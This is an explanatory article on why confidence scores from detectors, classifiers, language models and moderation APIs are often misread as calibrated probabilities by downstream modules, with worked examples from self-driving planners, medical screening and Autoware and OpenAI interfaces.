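# Misusing detector confidence scores as probabilities in downstream AI decisions

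## What is a confidence score, and when is it a probability?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a machine learning model attaches to an output, with higher numbers indicating more confidence. In many AI systems, an upstream module produces a score and a downstream module acts on it. The downstream module often treats the score as the probability that the output is correct, though in many cases it is not.

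A self-driving car's camera model draws a box around part of an image and outputs "pedestrian 0.3". The planner, the software that sets the car's path and speed, must now brake or carry on. If three in ten boxes with that score contain a person, the car should almost certainly slow down. If only one in two hundred does, braking for every such box would make the car nearly undriveable. The planner receives the same score in both cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) explains why accuracy is not enough with a similar example, in which the car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network is unsure whether something is in the way. The car can follow that rule only if the score's values have a known meaning.

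### Where the number comes from

The last layer of a neural network produces raw outputs, or logits, which can be any real numbers. For a yes-or-no question, the model usually then applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, and moves large positive logits close to 1 and large negative logits close to 0. For a choice among several classes, the model uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1.

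Neither formula uses any information about how often the model is right. Suppose the logit behind the pedestrian box is −0.85, which the sigmoid turns into 0.30. If every logit from the detector were doubled, each box would stay on the same side of 0.5 and the ranking would not change, but this box would score 0.15. At most one of those numbers can be the frequency of pedestrians among such boxes, and the sigmoid gives no reason to prefer either. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call softmax values "pseudo-probabilities" on these grounds. Normalising the outputs to the range from 0 to 1 does not make them match observed frequencies, or even obey the laws of probability.

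The way classifiers are trained gives some reason to expect their scores to be probabilities. Developers usually train them to minimise the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The true conditional probabilities achieve the lowest possible expected log loss, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data would output them. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee holds only in that limit. Real networks are trained on finite data and overfit it.

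### Calibration on ten detections

The property that the planner needs is calibration. Let Y be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. A score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p, for every value p that the score takes.

If a detector's scores are probabilities, three in ten boxes with a score of 0.3 contain a pedestrian, and nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 do. No finite sample can confirm this exactly, because scores are continuous and few boxes share the same one. In practice, people sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the fraction of its boxes that contain a pedestrian. Here are ten invented detections, with the truth filled in afterwards.

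| Box | Score | Pedestrian? (1 = yes) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.6561 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.3600 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |

Splitting the scores at 0.5 gives two groups of five. The upper five average 0.90, but only three of those boxes contain a pedestrian, a frequency of 0.60. The lower five average 0.30, and two contain a pedestrian, a frequency of 0.40. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with average score on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here the upper group's point, (0.90, 0.60), is well below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence, and the lower group's point, (0.30, 0.40), is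 slightly above it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It averages the gaps between score and frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. In this table, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. Because an average can hide a large gap in one bin, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters. Here it is 0.30.

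The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. Here it is 0.257, the average of the last column. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

ECE depends on how the scores are binned, as the same ten lines show. With all the boxes in a single bin, the average score is 0.60 and the frequency is 0.50, so the ECE is 0.10. With each box in its own bin, the ECE is 0.40, although the detector is the same. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, and narrow bins contain so few cases that chance alone creates gaps between score and frequency. Even the five boxes in the upper bin are too few, because a detector whose 0.9 scores were true probabilities would still get three or fewer out of five right about one time in twelve. Minderer and colleagues found that, within one family of image models, the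 more accurate models were better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins, because the error from small bins is larger for less accurate models.

### Calibrated and useless, or miscalibrated and well ordered

Half of the ten boxes contain a pedestrian, so a forecaster that ignores the images and always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on this table, with an ECE of 0. Its Brier score is 0.250, slightly better than the detector's 0.257. But it is useless to the planner, because it gives an empty road and a child at the kerb the same score.

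The detector's advantage over this forecaster is ranking quality, or how well scores place correct outputs above incorrect ones, whatever their numerical values. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. The table has 25 such pairs, and the pedestrian has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. The constant forecaster gets 0.5, the same as coin-flipping.

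Scores can lose their calibration without changing their ranking. A second detector that gives the top five boxes 0.6 and the bottom five 0.4 has an ECE of 0, because those scores match the observed frequencies. Squaring every score, as Google PAIR's interactive explainer *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* does with rain forecasts, changes them to 0.36 and 0.16. The order stays the same, and if the decision threshold (the score above which the system acts) were also squared, it would select the same boxes as before. But the ECE rises to 0.24, and a planner that kept its old threshold of 0.5 would no longer brake for any of the boxes.

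The Brier score responds to both properties, and Richardson and Pospisil (2021), in *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*, set out how it divides:

Brier score = miscalibration − sharpness + base-rate uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a score and the frequency at that score. Sharpness is the average squared distance of those frequencies from the overall base rate, and the last term is the base rate times one minus itself. For the second detector, this gives 0 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.24. After squaring its scores, it gives 0.0576 − 0.01 + 0.25, or about 0.298. Squaring increases miscalibration but leaves sharpness unchanged. The guide *Probability calibration* from scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, warns that a model with a lower Brier score than another may still be worse calibrated if it separates the cases much better.

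Whether a score needs to be a probability depends on how it is used. Richardson and Pospisil, writing as data scientists at Google, give the example of online advertising. Putting ads in order of their chance of a click requires only a good ranking, but predicting the number of clicks, or withholding ads whose expected revenue is below their cost, requires probabilities. They also describe a spam filter that takes as input another model's score for how important an email is. If the importance model drifts and all its scores rise without changing the order of the emails, its own team can adjust its threshold and see nothing wrong. The spam filter still receives the inflated scores, so it treats more mail as important and lets more spam through.

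Real perception models show the same split between ranking and calibration. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that build three-dimensional scenes from images and attach a confidence to every pixel. In all seven, confidence correctly ranked the errors within an image. But the models were overconfident wherever they could be checked against the true geometry, most of all where their confidence was highest. A correction with two fitted constants removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking, so a test of ranking alone would not have detected the problem.

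### Probability of what, among which cases?

The detector output "pedestrian 0.3" doesn't specify an event (Y = 1) or a population of cases over which to count frequencies, and the definition of calibration requires both.

A pedestrian score of 0.3 might be the chance that the box contains any part of a person, or that it fits a person's outline closely enough to count as correct in a benchmark. The planner needs the chance of a different event, such as someone being in the car's path two seconds from now. A score can be calibrated for one of these events and far off for the others. Most published figures also measure only what Minderer and colleagues call top-label calibration, which covers just the score of the class that the model ranks first. If the detector gives "lamp post" 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.3, a good top-label result supports trusting the 0.6 but provides no evidence about the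 0.3, which is the number the planner most needs.

Whether a score is a probability also depends on the population of boxes. Suppose that 1,000 boxes score 0.3 and 300 of them contain pedestrians, so the detector is calibrated at that score. If 800 of the boxes come from daytime driving, with 160 pedestrians, and 200 from night driving, with 140, then a score of 0.3 is correct overall but means a 20% chance by day and a 70% chance by night. Richardson and Pospisil observe that only the true model is calibrated on every slice of the data at once, such as day and night. They advise calibrating globally and then on the few slices that affect important decisions.

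A model can also lose its calibration when the population changes. Google PAIR shows this with a rain forecaster that becomes miscalibrated when rain becomes rarer, although the model stays the same. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to fit or calibrate a model and the data it is used on. In the 3D reconstruction audit, new images alone were enough to cause miscalibration. A confidence output trained to the optimum of its training loss was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames.

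The statement "the detector is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the data and the event it covers. A planner can use a statement such as "Among boxes that this detector produced in daytime city driving last year, those with a score near 0.3 contained a pedestrian 30% of the time." Calibrated probabilities are very useful because, as Hullman and colleagues note, they let decision makers weigh risks by how bad each error would be for them, even if the model's training weighted those errors differently.

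### What measurements of real models have found

Weather forecasters worked on the problem first. The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described a controversy already more than fifty years old. In machine learning, Platt (1999) argued that a classifier should output a calibrated probability so that later processing can use it. Support vector machines, a leading method at the time, did not, so Platt fitted a sigmoid to their outputs. This was an early form of recalibration, which uses held-out data to fit a function that maps scores to observed frequencies. Neural networks seemed not to need recalibration, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found them well calibrated. The same paper found that naive Bayes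 classifiers, which treat features as independent even when they are not, pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Twelve years later Guo and colleagues reported that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer network had 16.53%. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Their explanation is that after a large network has learned to classify nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its log loss on those images by pushing its scores closer to 1. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network overfitted the log loss, so its classifications improved as its probabilities got worse.

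The common claim that neural networks are overconfident is now a poor guide to image models. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 of these models and found that several recent families, notably Vision Transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then tested a newer generation and found that these models were underconfident on the standard ImageNet photographs, meaning that they were right more often than their scores implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for a less accurate Vision Transformer. The ImageNet results did not carry over to four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, the older type of design, were better calibrated regardless of generation. It seems that neither a model's age nor its accuracy shows whether its scores are too high or too low, so someone has to measure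 this on the task in question.

A language model's calibration depends heavily on the training that follows pretraining. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions before and after the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Average ECE rose from about 0.06 to 0.22 even as accuracy improved. In the worst case, the smaller Gemma 3 model, it rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Calibration also depends on the kind of reward used in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the most overconfidence in models rewarded for correctness alone, and good calibration in models whose reward included a Brier-type term.

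Calibration errors can be very large. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, *BAS* (2026) measured ECEs of typically 60 to 90% before recalibration, which is possible only if a model is nearly always sure and usually wrong. But *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), which studied models that take both images and text, found OpenAI's o3 well calibrated on every task tested, while most of the other models were overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) fairly describes the evidence on language models as mixed.

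Scores like these drive further decisions mainly in three settings. In perception, detectors feed the trackers and planners of cars and robots. Language model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and other software, may act on stated confidence, which is the probability the model gives, in words or digits, that its own answer is correct. Reward models, usually trained on human preferences, score outputs so that developers can use the scores to train or select another model. It is often unclear what event a reward score could be the probability of.

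## What does a decision lose by taking a score at face value?

A module that acts on a score can go wrong in two ways. A car can brake for a shadow, which is a false positive, or drive on towards a person, which is a false negative. Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of these two errors, and let p be the true probability that the object ahead is a pedestrian. Braking is the wrong choice with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Driving on is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Braking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

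p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold that the costs imply. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general form in which correct decisions can also have costs. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. With unequal costs, it can be rational to act as if a claim is true when it is probably false. Elkan's example is refusing a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

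Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed pedestrian as a loss of 50. Fifty is far too low for a human life, but it keeps the arithmetic readable. The car should then brake whenever the probability that an object is a person exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.01 to a group of objects, 5% of which are pedestrians. A planner that takes the score at face value calculates an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.50 for driving on and 0.99 for braking, so it drives on. The true expected losses are 0.05 × 50 = 2.50 for driving on and 0.95 for braking. The planner's choice therefore adds an average loss of 1.55 per object because the score was four percentage points too low.

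### Only errors that change the action cost anything

A much larger error can be harmless. If only 60% of objects with a score of 0.90 are pedestrians, the score is off by 30 percentage points, but the car would correctly brake at either probability.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove the general rule. If the score and the true frequency are on the same side of the threshold, miscalibration costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is

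(C_FP + C_FN) × the distance between the true frequency and the threshold.

For the objects above, this gives 51 × (0.05 − 0.0196) = 1.55, as before. The score doesn't appear in the formula, so the loss would be the same whether the detector scored these objects at 0.019 or 0.0001.

This makes ECE a poor guide to what a decision loses. Two detectors might each be perfectly calibrated except on a tenth of their objects. The first gives that tenth a score of 0.01 when 5% are pedestrians, so its ECE is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, which most developers would consider very good. The car loses 155 units per thousand objects as a result. The second gives its tenth a score of 0.90 when 60% are pedestrians. The car loses nothing from this error, even though the ECE is 0.03, more than seven times as high.

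ECE does set a ceiling on the loss. When a score and the true frequency are on opposite sides of the threshold, the frequency is no farther from the threshold than from the score. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees*, use this to show that the average excess cost is at most (C_FP + C_FN) times the average calibration error. For the first detector, the ceiling is 51 × 0.004, or 0.204 per object, not far above the actual loss of 0.155. If a missed pedestrian cost 5,000, the same ECE would allow a loss of about 20 per object.

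Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formula on hate speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The loss they estimated from each model's calibration curve closely predicted how much recalibration improved its decisions (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other measures of calibration error hardly predicted the improvement. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which concerns weather-dependent decisions, likewise places the need for calibration where the cost curves of two actions cross. ECE also ignores the direction of an error. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* gives an invented cancer example in which an ECE of 0.0675 becomes 0.1275 once underestimates count five times as much as overestimates.

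### When positives become rarer

A change in the base rate can also put scores on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a diagnostic model is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease, then adopted by a screening clinic where only 1% do. If only the base rate differs between the two sites, a score of 0.5 at the clinic corresponds to about an 8% chance of disease.

Of 10,000 hospital patients, 1,000 are ill. Suppose 200 patients score 0.5 and, as calibration requires, 100 of them are ill. The model then gives this score to 10% of ill patients (100 of 1,000) and about 1.1% of healthy ones (100 of 9,000). Of 10,000 people at the clinic, 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. At the same rates, 10 ill people and 110 healthy people score 0.5, so the probability that someone with that score is ill is 10/120, or about 0.083.

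The general formula is simplest in odds, where the odds of p are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

In this case the old odds are 1 and the correction is (1/99) / (1/9) = 1/11, so the new odds are 1/11. These correspond to a probability of 1/12, which is 0.083 again.

Elkan's proof of an equivalent formula assumes that only the base rate has changed. Ill people at the clinic must have the same mix of features as ill people at the hospital, and the same must hold for healthy people. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption reasonable where the disease produces the features that the model uses, as in many diagnoses. It would fail if the clinic's patients had an earlier and milder form of the disease. They also note that developers often train medical models on data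 with a deliberately high share of positive cases, which makes a shift in base rate certain.

Suppose that doctors at both places should treat anyone with more than a 20% chance of illness. That means treating patients who score above 0.2 at the hospital but above 0.73 at the clinic, where the odds of illness at any given score are eleven times lower. If the clinic uses the hospital's cutoff, it will also treat everyone who scores between 0.2 and 0.73, for whom treatment does more harm than good on average.

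### The case for using raw scores

The best defence of raw scores is that a developer can use their order alone, without reading them as probabilities. The model, for example, ranks patients in the same order at the clinic as at the hospital. The developer can record what happened in past cases and choose the threshold that would have given the best results overall. In the braking example, the developer would learn from the logs that objects with a score of 0.01 are worth braking for, and would lower the threshold accordingly.

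Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if the true frequency of positives never falls as the score rises, a suitable threshold on the raw scores removes all the loss caused by miscalibration. If the frequency falls somewhere, recalibration still removes that loss, but no single threshold can. Elkan had already recommended tuning the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, whose scores are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly.

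*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) shows how much can depend on this choice by comparing a naive Bayes model with a decision tree on the same data. The naive Bayes model ranked cases better (AUROC 0.79 against 0.67) but had a worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). The table gives each model's expected loss, averaged over all possible balances between the two error costs.

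| How the threshold is set | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, reading scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| From the costs, using only the ranking | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The last method ranks the cases and flags a share of them from one end, with the size of the share depending on the costs. The naive Bayes model used with this method has the lowest loss in the table, but someone who read its scores as probabilities would have chosen the decision tree.

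A ranking is also the right basis for a decision when the number of actions is fixed. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of allocating a limited number of intensive care beds.

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it must not touch. The system carried out a push if the predicted probability of a hazard was 0.23 or less. The researchers then trained the model further on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened, and this inflated the hazard probabilities. With the same threshold, the system wrongly rejected a push in about 13% of cases,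 up from 1.7%. On a scale where a certain success is worth 100, it scored 3.2 points less per decision than a model that had learned from the same comparisons without the distortion.

Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed that loss. But finding the new threshold required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to make unnecessary. Tuning a threshold in effect recalibrates the score at one point on the scale. Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise observe that tuning in general takes as much work as recalibration, because both require an estimate of how often each score is right.

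### Where one tuned threshold is not enough

One point is sufficient for one decision with fixed costs under stable conditions. Many systems have no such decision.

The possible gains and losses often differ from case to case. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, discuss a charity that spends $0.68 on each request for a donation. It should write to a person only if the probability of a donation, times the likely amount, exceeds $0.68. The threshold is 34% for someone who would give $2 and 3.4% for someone who would give $20. Knowing who is more likely to donate therefore isn't enough to decide whom to write to, since a less likely donor might give much more. Similarly, if a needless stop by the car counts as a loss of 5 rather than 1 because a lorry is close behind, the braking threshold rises from 0.02 to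 0.09. A developer could tune a separate threshold for every such situation, but would need enough recorded outcomes in each.

Several modules may also use the same score. False alarms and misses would have different consequences for the planner, a module that dips the headlights, and a module that saves video for human review, so each would need its own threshold, and each team would have to retune it whenever the detector changed. The spam filter described earlier went wrong in this way.

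A system can also lose a correct ranking when it does arithmetic with the scores. Suppose two detectors both give one object 0.6, but give another object 0.9 and 0.2. The averages are 0.60 and 0.55, so the first object ranks higher. Squaring every score preserves each detector's ranking but changes the averages to 0.36 and 0.425, so the second object ranks higher. Multiplying scores by the size of a possible harm can reverse a ranking in the same way.

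In one such case from the robot experiment, the system had to choose among several pushes. It computed each one's value as the probability of success minus three times the probability of a hazard and took the best, so there was no threshold to tune. Shi and colleagues found that the distorted model lost 4.7 and 5.9 points more than the undistorted one in two training runs. These figures need care because much of the inflated hazard probability was on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube being both on and off the table. With those outcomes excluded, the extra loss in choosing among pushes fell to 1.6 points, and the loss under the old threshold averaged less than 1 point.

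Finally, uncalibrated scores make it harder to adjust a threshold when conditions change. The clinic needed to move its threshold from 0.2 to 0.73, and it could calculate this from the new base rate alone, without new diagnoses, because the hospital's scores were calibrated. If the hospital had only tuned a threshold on uncalibrated scores, it would have known which score corresponds to a 20% chance of illness among its own patients, but nobody would have measured which score corresponds to 73% among those patients, which the clinic would need.

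### Testing models at the thresholds that matter

If the threshold varies or is not known exactly, a developer has to decide which thresholds to test a model at. Flores, Schiff and colleagues argue that researchers mostly get this wrong. They used a language model to help survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy measures the harm from errors only if both kinds are equally harmful, which for the car would mean that hitting a person is no worse than stopping for a shadow. The Brier score, which fewer than 15% of papers used, equals the average harm from errors over every threshold from 0 to 1. That is an improvement, but it gives thresholds above 0.5 as much weight as those below, and a car should brake before the chance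 of a pedestrian reaches 50%.

They propose averaging the cost only over the range that people consider plausible. If the range runs from a to b, the developer raises any score below a to a, lowers any score above b to b, and computes the Brier score. The developer then treats the true outcomes as forecasts, adjusts them the same way, and subtracts their Brier score from the first. Dividing the difference by b − a gives the average cost over the range.

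They apply this to four models that predict the risk of breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen as a preventive to women at high enough risk, but authorities differ on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, which the researchers had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. For thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, however, it was the best, with an average loss of 0.00055 against 0.00066. A developer who selected on the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model that was most useful for deciding whether to prescribe tamoxifen.

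Someone still has to justify the chosen range, and the method assumes that users will treat the scores as probabilities. But it fits what is known about where errors do harm, and it seems clearly better than accuracy whenever one of the two errors does more harm than the other.

### For whom is calibration enough?

Calibrated scores are all a decision-maker needs, in the sense that no rule of the form "whenever I would have done this, do that instead" would improve on decisions that rely on them. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calibrated forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time, and no such rule would do better. The gain from the best such rule is called swap regret.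 Scores are calibrated if and only if everyone who relies on them alone has zero swap regret, however they value the outcomes. When calibration is imperfect, swap regret is at most twice the ECE for outcomes valued between 0 and 1, and this bound grows in proportion to the stakes.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it also covers a forecaster that gives every object the base rate, which is calibrated but useless. If 1% of objects are pedestrians and every object scores 0.01, the planner never brakes and hits every pedestrian. The planner still has no swap regret, because driving on has an average loss of 0.50 per object, while always braking would have an average loss of 0.99.

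The same thing happens less visibly when objects with different true probabilities share a score. Suppose a calibrated score is 0.015 and half of the objects with this score are near a crossing and have a 3% chance of being a pedestrian, while the other half have no chance of being one. The planner drives past all of them, at an average cost of 0.75. If it could distinguish the two halves, it would brake for the first, and the average cost would fall to about 0.49. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this spread in true probabilities "grouping loss". Recalibration cannot remove it, because the score is already right on average.

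The guarantee also holds only for people or modules that know nothing beyond the score. In a 2024 blog post on calibration and decision-making, Jessica Hullman observes that this fits poorly with the usual reason for keeping a human expert involved, which is that the expert may know something the model does not. If experts were meant simply to trust the score, one could automate the decision. She adds that calibration does not help a doctor who must justify an individual decision, since two calibrated models can give the same patient different risks.

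Extra information can even make a calibrated score misleading. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that in some situations the scores are perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sensible guide, yet every policy that makes action more likely as confidence rises is suboptimal. In an invented example, a surgeon should operate if the chance of benefit is above 70%. The model gives 100 patients a score of 0.4 and another 100 a score of 0.6, and the surgeon is hopeful about half of each group.

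| | Surgeon hopeful | Surgeon doubtful | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score 0.4 | 80% benefit | 0% benefit | 40% benefit |
| Model's score 0.6 | 60% benefit | 60% benefit | 60% benefit |

Suppose a score of 0.4 reflects an unclear scan, for which the surgeon's own examination is decisive. The right policy could then be to operate only when the score is 0.4 and the surgeon is hopeful. A surgeon is unlikely to discover this policy, because it means operating on some patients at 0.4 while refusing all patients at 0.6. The model's scores are correct on average over the surgeon's opinions, but not for each opinion separately.

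Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores aligned if the true chance of the outcome never falls when the model's confidence and the person's confidence rise. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with an AI adviser whose alignment the researchers could vary, and better alignment went with better results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that with perfect alignment the best policy is to act above a threshold on the model's score, but that the threshold depends on how confident the person already was. Similarly, if a planner also has a radar reading, the right threshold for its camera score may depend on what the radar has detected.

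## How do scores come to be labelled as probabilities between modules?

The engineers who write a planner often did not train the detector. They learn what the detector's scores mean from the interface (the agreed format for passing data between modules) and from a line or two of documentation for each field. If a score's field is called "probability", they have little reason to suspect it contains anything else.

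### Driving software

Autoware is an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles. Its modules exchange messages in formats built on ROS (Robot Operating System), a common framework for robot software. The message for an object's class, defined in ROS's *ObjectClassification*, contains a label, such as car or pedestrian, and a number called `probability`, with the comment "Classification probability. Range: 0.0 to 1.0". According to ROS's *Changelog for package autoware_perception_msgs*, Autoware's developers added the range in April 2026, while documenting units and ranges in several messages. In the same change, they gave a traffic light field called `confidence` the same range.

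The Open Simulation Interface, a format for exchanging data between driving simulators and the software under test, has a field called `existence_probability`. The *osi3::LidarDetection Struct Reference* describes the field in a note as "Used as confidence measure", and the listed rules require only that the value lie between 0 and 1. According to the definition, the value does not depend on "past experience with similar detections". The drafters probably meant that a sender should not raise the value because it detected the object a moment earlier. Taken literally, though, the phrase would rule out recalibration, which relies on how often similar detections were correct.

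Neither definition requires the sender to supply calibrated values, so a sender could put a raw sigmoid output in `existence_probability` without breaking the specification. An automatic range check would reject a value of 1.3 but accept 0.9 from a detector that is right 60% of the time. Other fields in the same lidar message are defined more strictly. Height is in metres, so a sender that gave it in feet would break the specification, and `position_rmse` is the root mean squared error of the measured position, which an engineer could check against surveyed positions.

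At least one Autoware detector has put a confidence score in a field named as a probability. The package finds objects in lidar data with a neural network, and an older copy of the Autoware Foundation's *lidar_centerpoint* documentation lists as a known limit that `existence_probability` holds the network's classification confidence, "not probability". This warning is on the detector's web page, not in the message that carries the score. PIX Moving's *LiDAR Based Perception* describes a chain in which the detected objects go to a tracker, which follows them over time, and then to a module that predicts their paths. An engineer working on the prediction module would have to look up the detector's documentation to find the warning.

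By default, the same detector discards every object that scores below 0.4. The planner in the earlier example should brake at a 2% chance of a pedestrian, but it would never receive an object that scored 0.3. It therefore could not apply its threshold even if the scores were calibrated.

### OpenAI's moderation scores

Developers use OpenAI's Moderation API to check text and images for harmful content. For each of 13 categories, such as harassment or violence, the API returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1.

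OpenAI has changed its description of its moderation scores at least twice. An earlier version of its reference, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, called them raw scores that "should not be interpreted as probabilities". *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) then introduced a model whose scores "more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies. In its current guide, OpenAI describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and includes neither the earlier warning nor the claim about probability.

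The event has also changed, from violating a policy to containing a kind of content. In one of the guide's examples, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame depicts violence, but many sites would allow it. On those sites, even a score perfectly calibrated for "contains violence" would be far too high as the probability of "breaks our rules".

Outsiders can't easily check whether the scores are calibrated. Neither the 2024 announcement nor OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a measure of calibration. The later document gives the model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) in each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but these figures are not evidence for it because AUPRC measures only ranking quality.

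The API returns some scores for categories that the model has not checked. Seven of the categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text, and the API returns 0 for all seven when an image is sent without text. As a probability, 0 would mean that such content is certainly absent. A developer can distinguish an unchecked category from one that was checked and scored 0 only by also reading a separate field, which lists the types of input that each score covers.

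Other companies then describe the scores in their own words. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library includes a wrapper that calls OpenAI's service and returns the result in the library's format. Its documentation page, *OpenAI Moderation*, calls each score a "calibrated per-category probability score". The wrapper also supports `text-moderation-latest`, from the older family of models that OpenAI did not describe as calibrated. It reports the highest category score as the overall score and rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if that score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. Even if every category's score were calibrated, the highest would not be the probability that the content is harmful in some way. If two categories each had a probability of 0.4 and never occurred together, the chance of one or the other would be 0.8, but the overall score would be 0.4, below the default threshold.

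The number 0.5 has no special meaning for OpenAI's flags either. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports an image that OpenAI flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, and asks whether to allow any flagged image that scores below 50%. Another user replies that OpenAI does not publish its cutoffs and probably tunes them by hand. The example implies that the cutoff for violence was no higher than 0.35. If the score is a probability, a cutoff of 0.35 is right when missing a violent image is about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm (0.65 / 0.35). The developer's rule would treat the two errors as equally bad, which might suit some sites but not others.

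### When the model behind a field changes

A model upgrade can change what a score means without changing the field's name. OpenAI presented calibration as a protection against this, writing in its forum notice *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with later ones. OpenAI is more cautious in its current guide, where it says it plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

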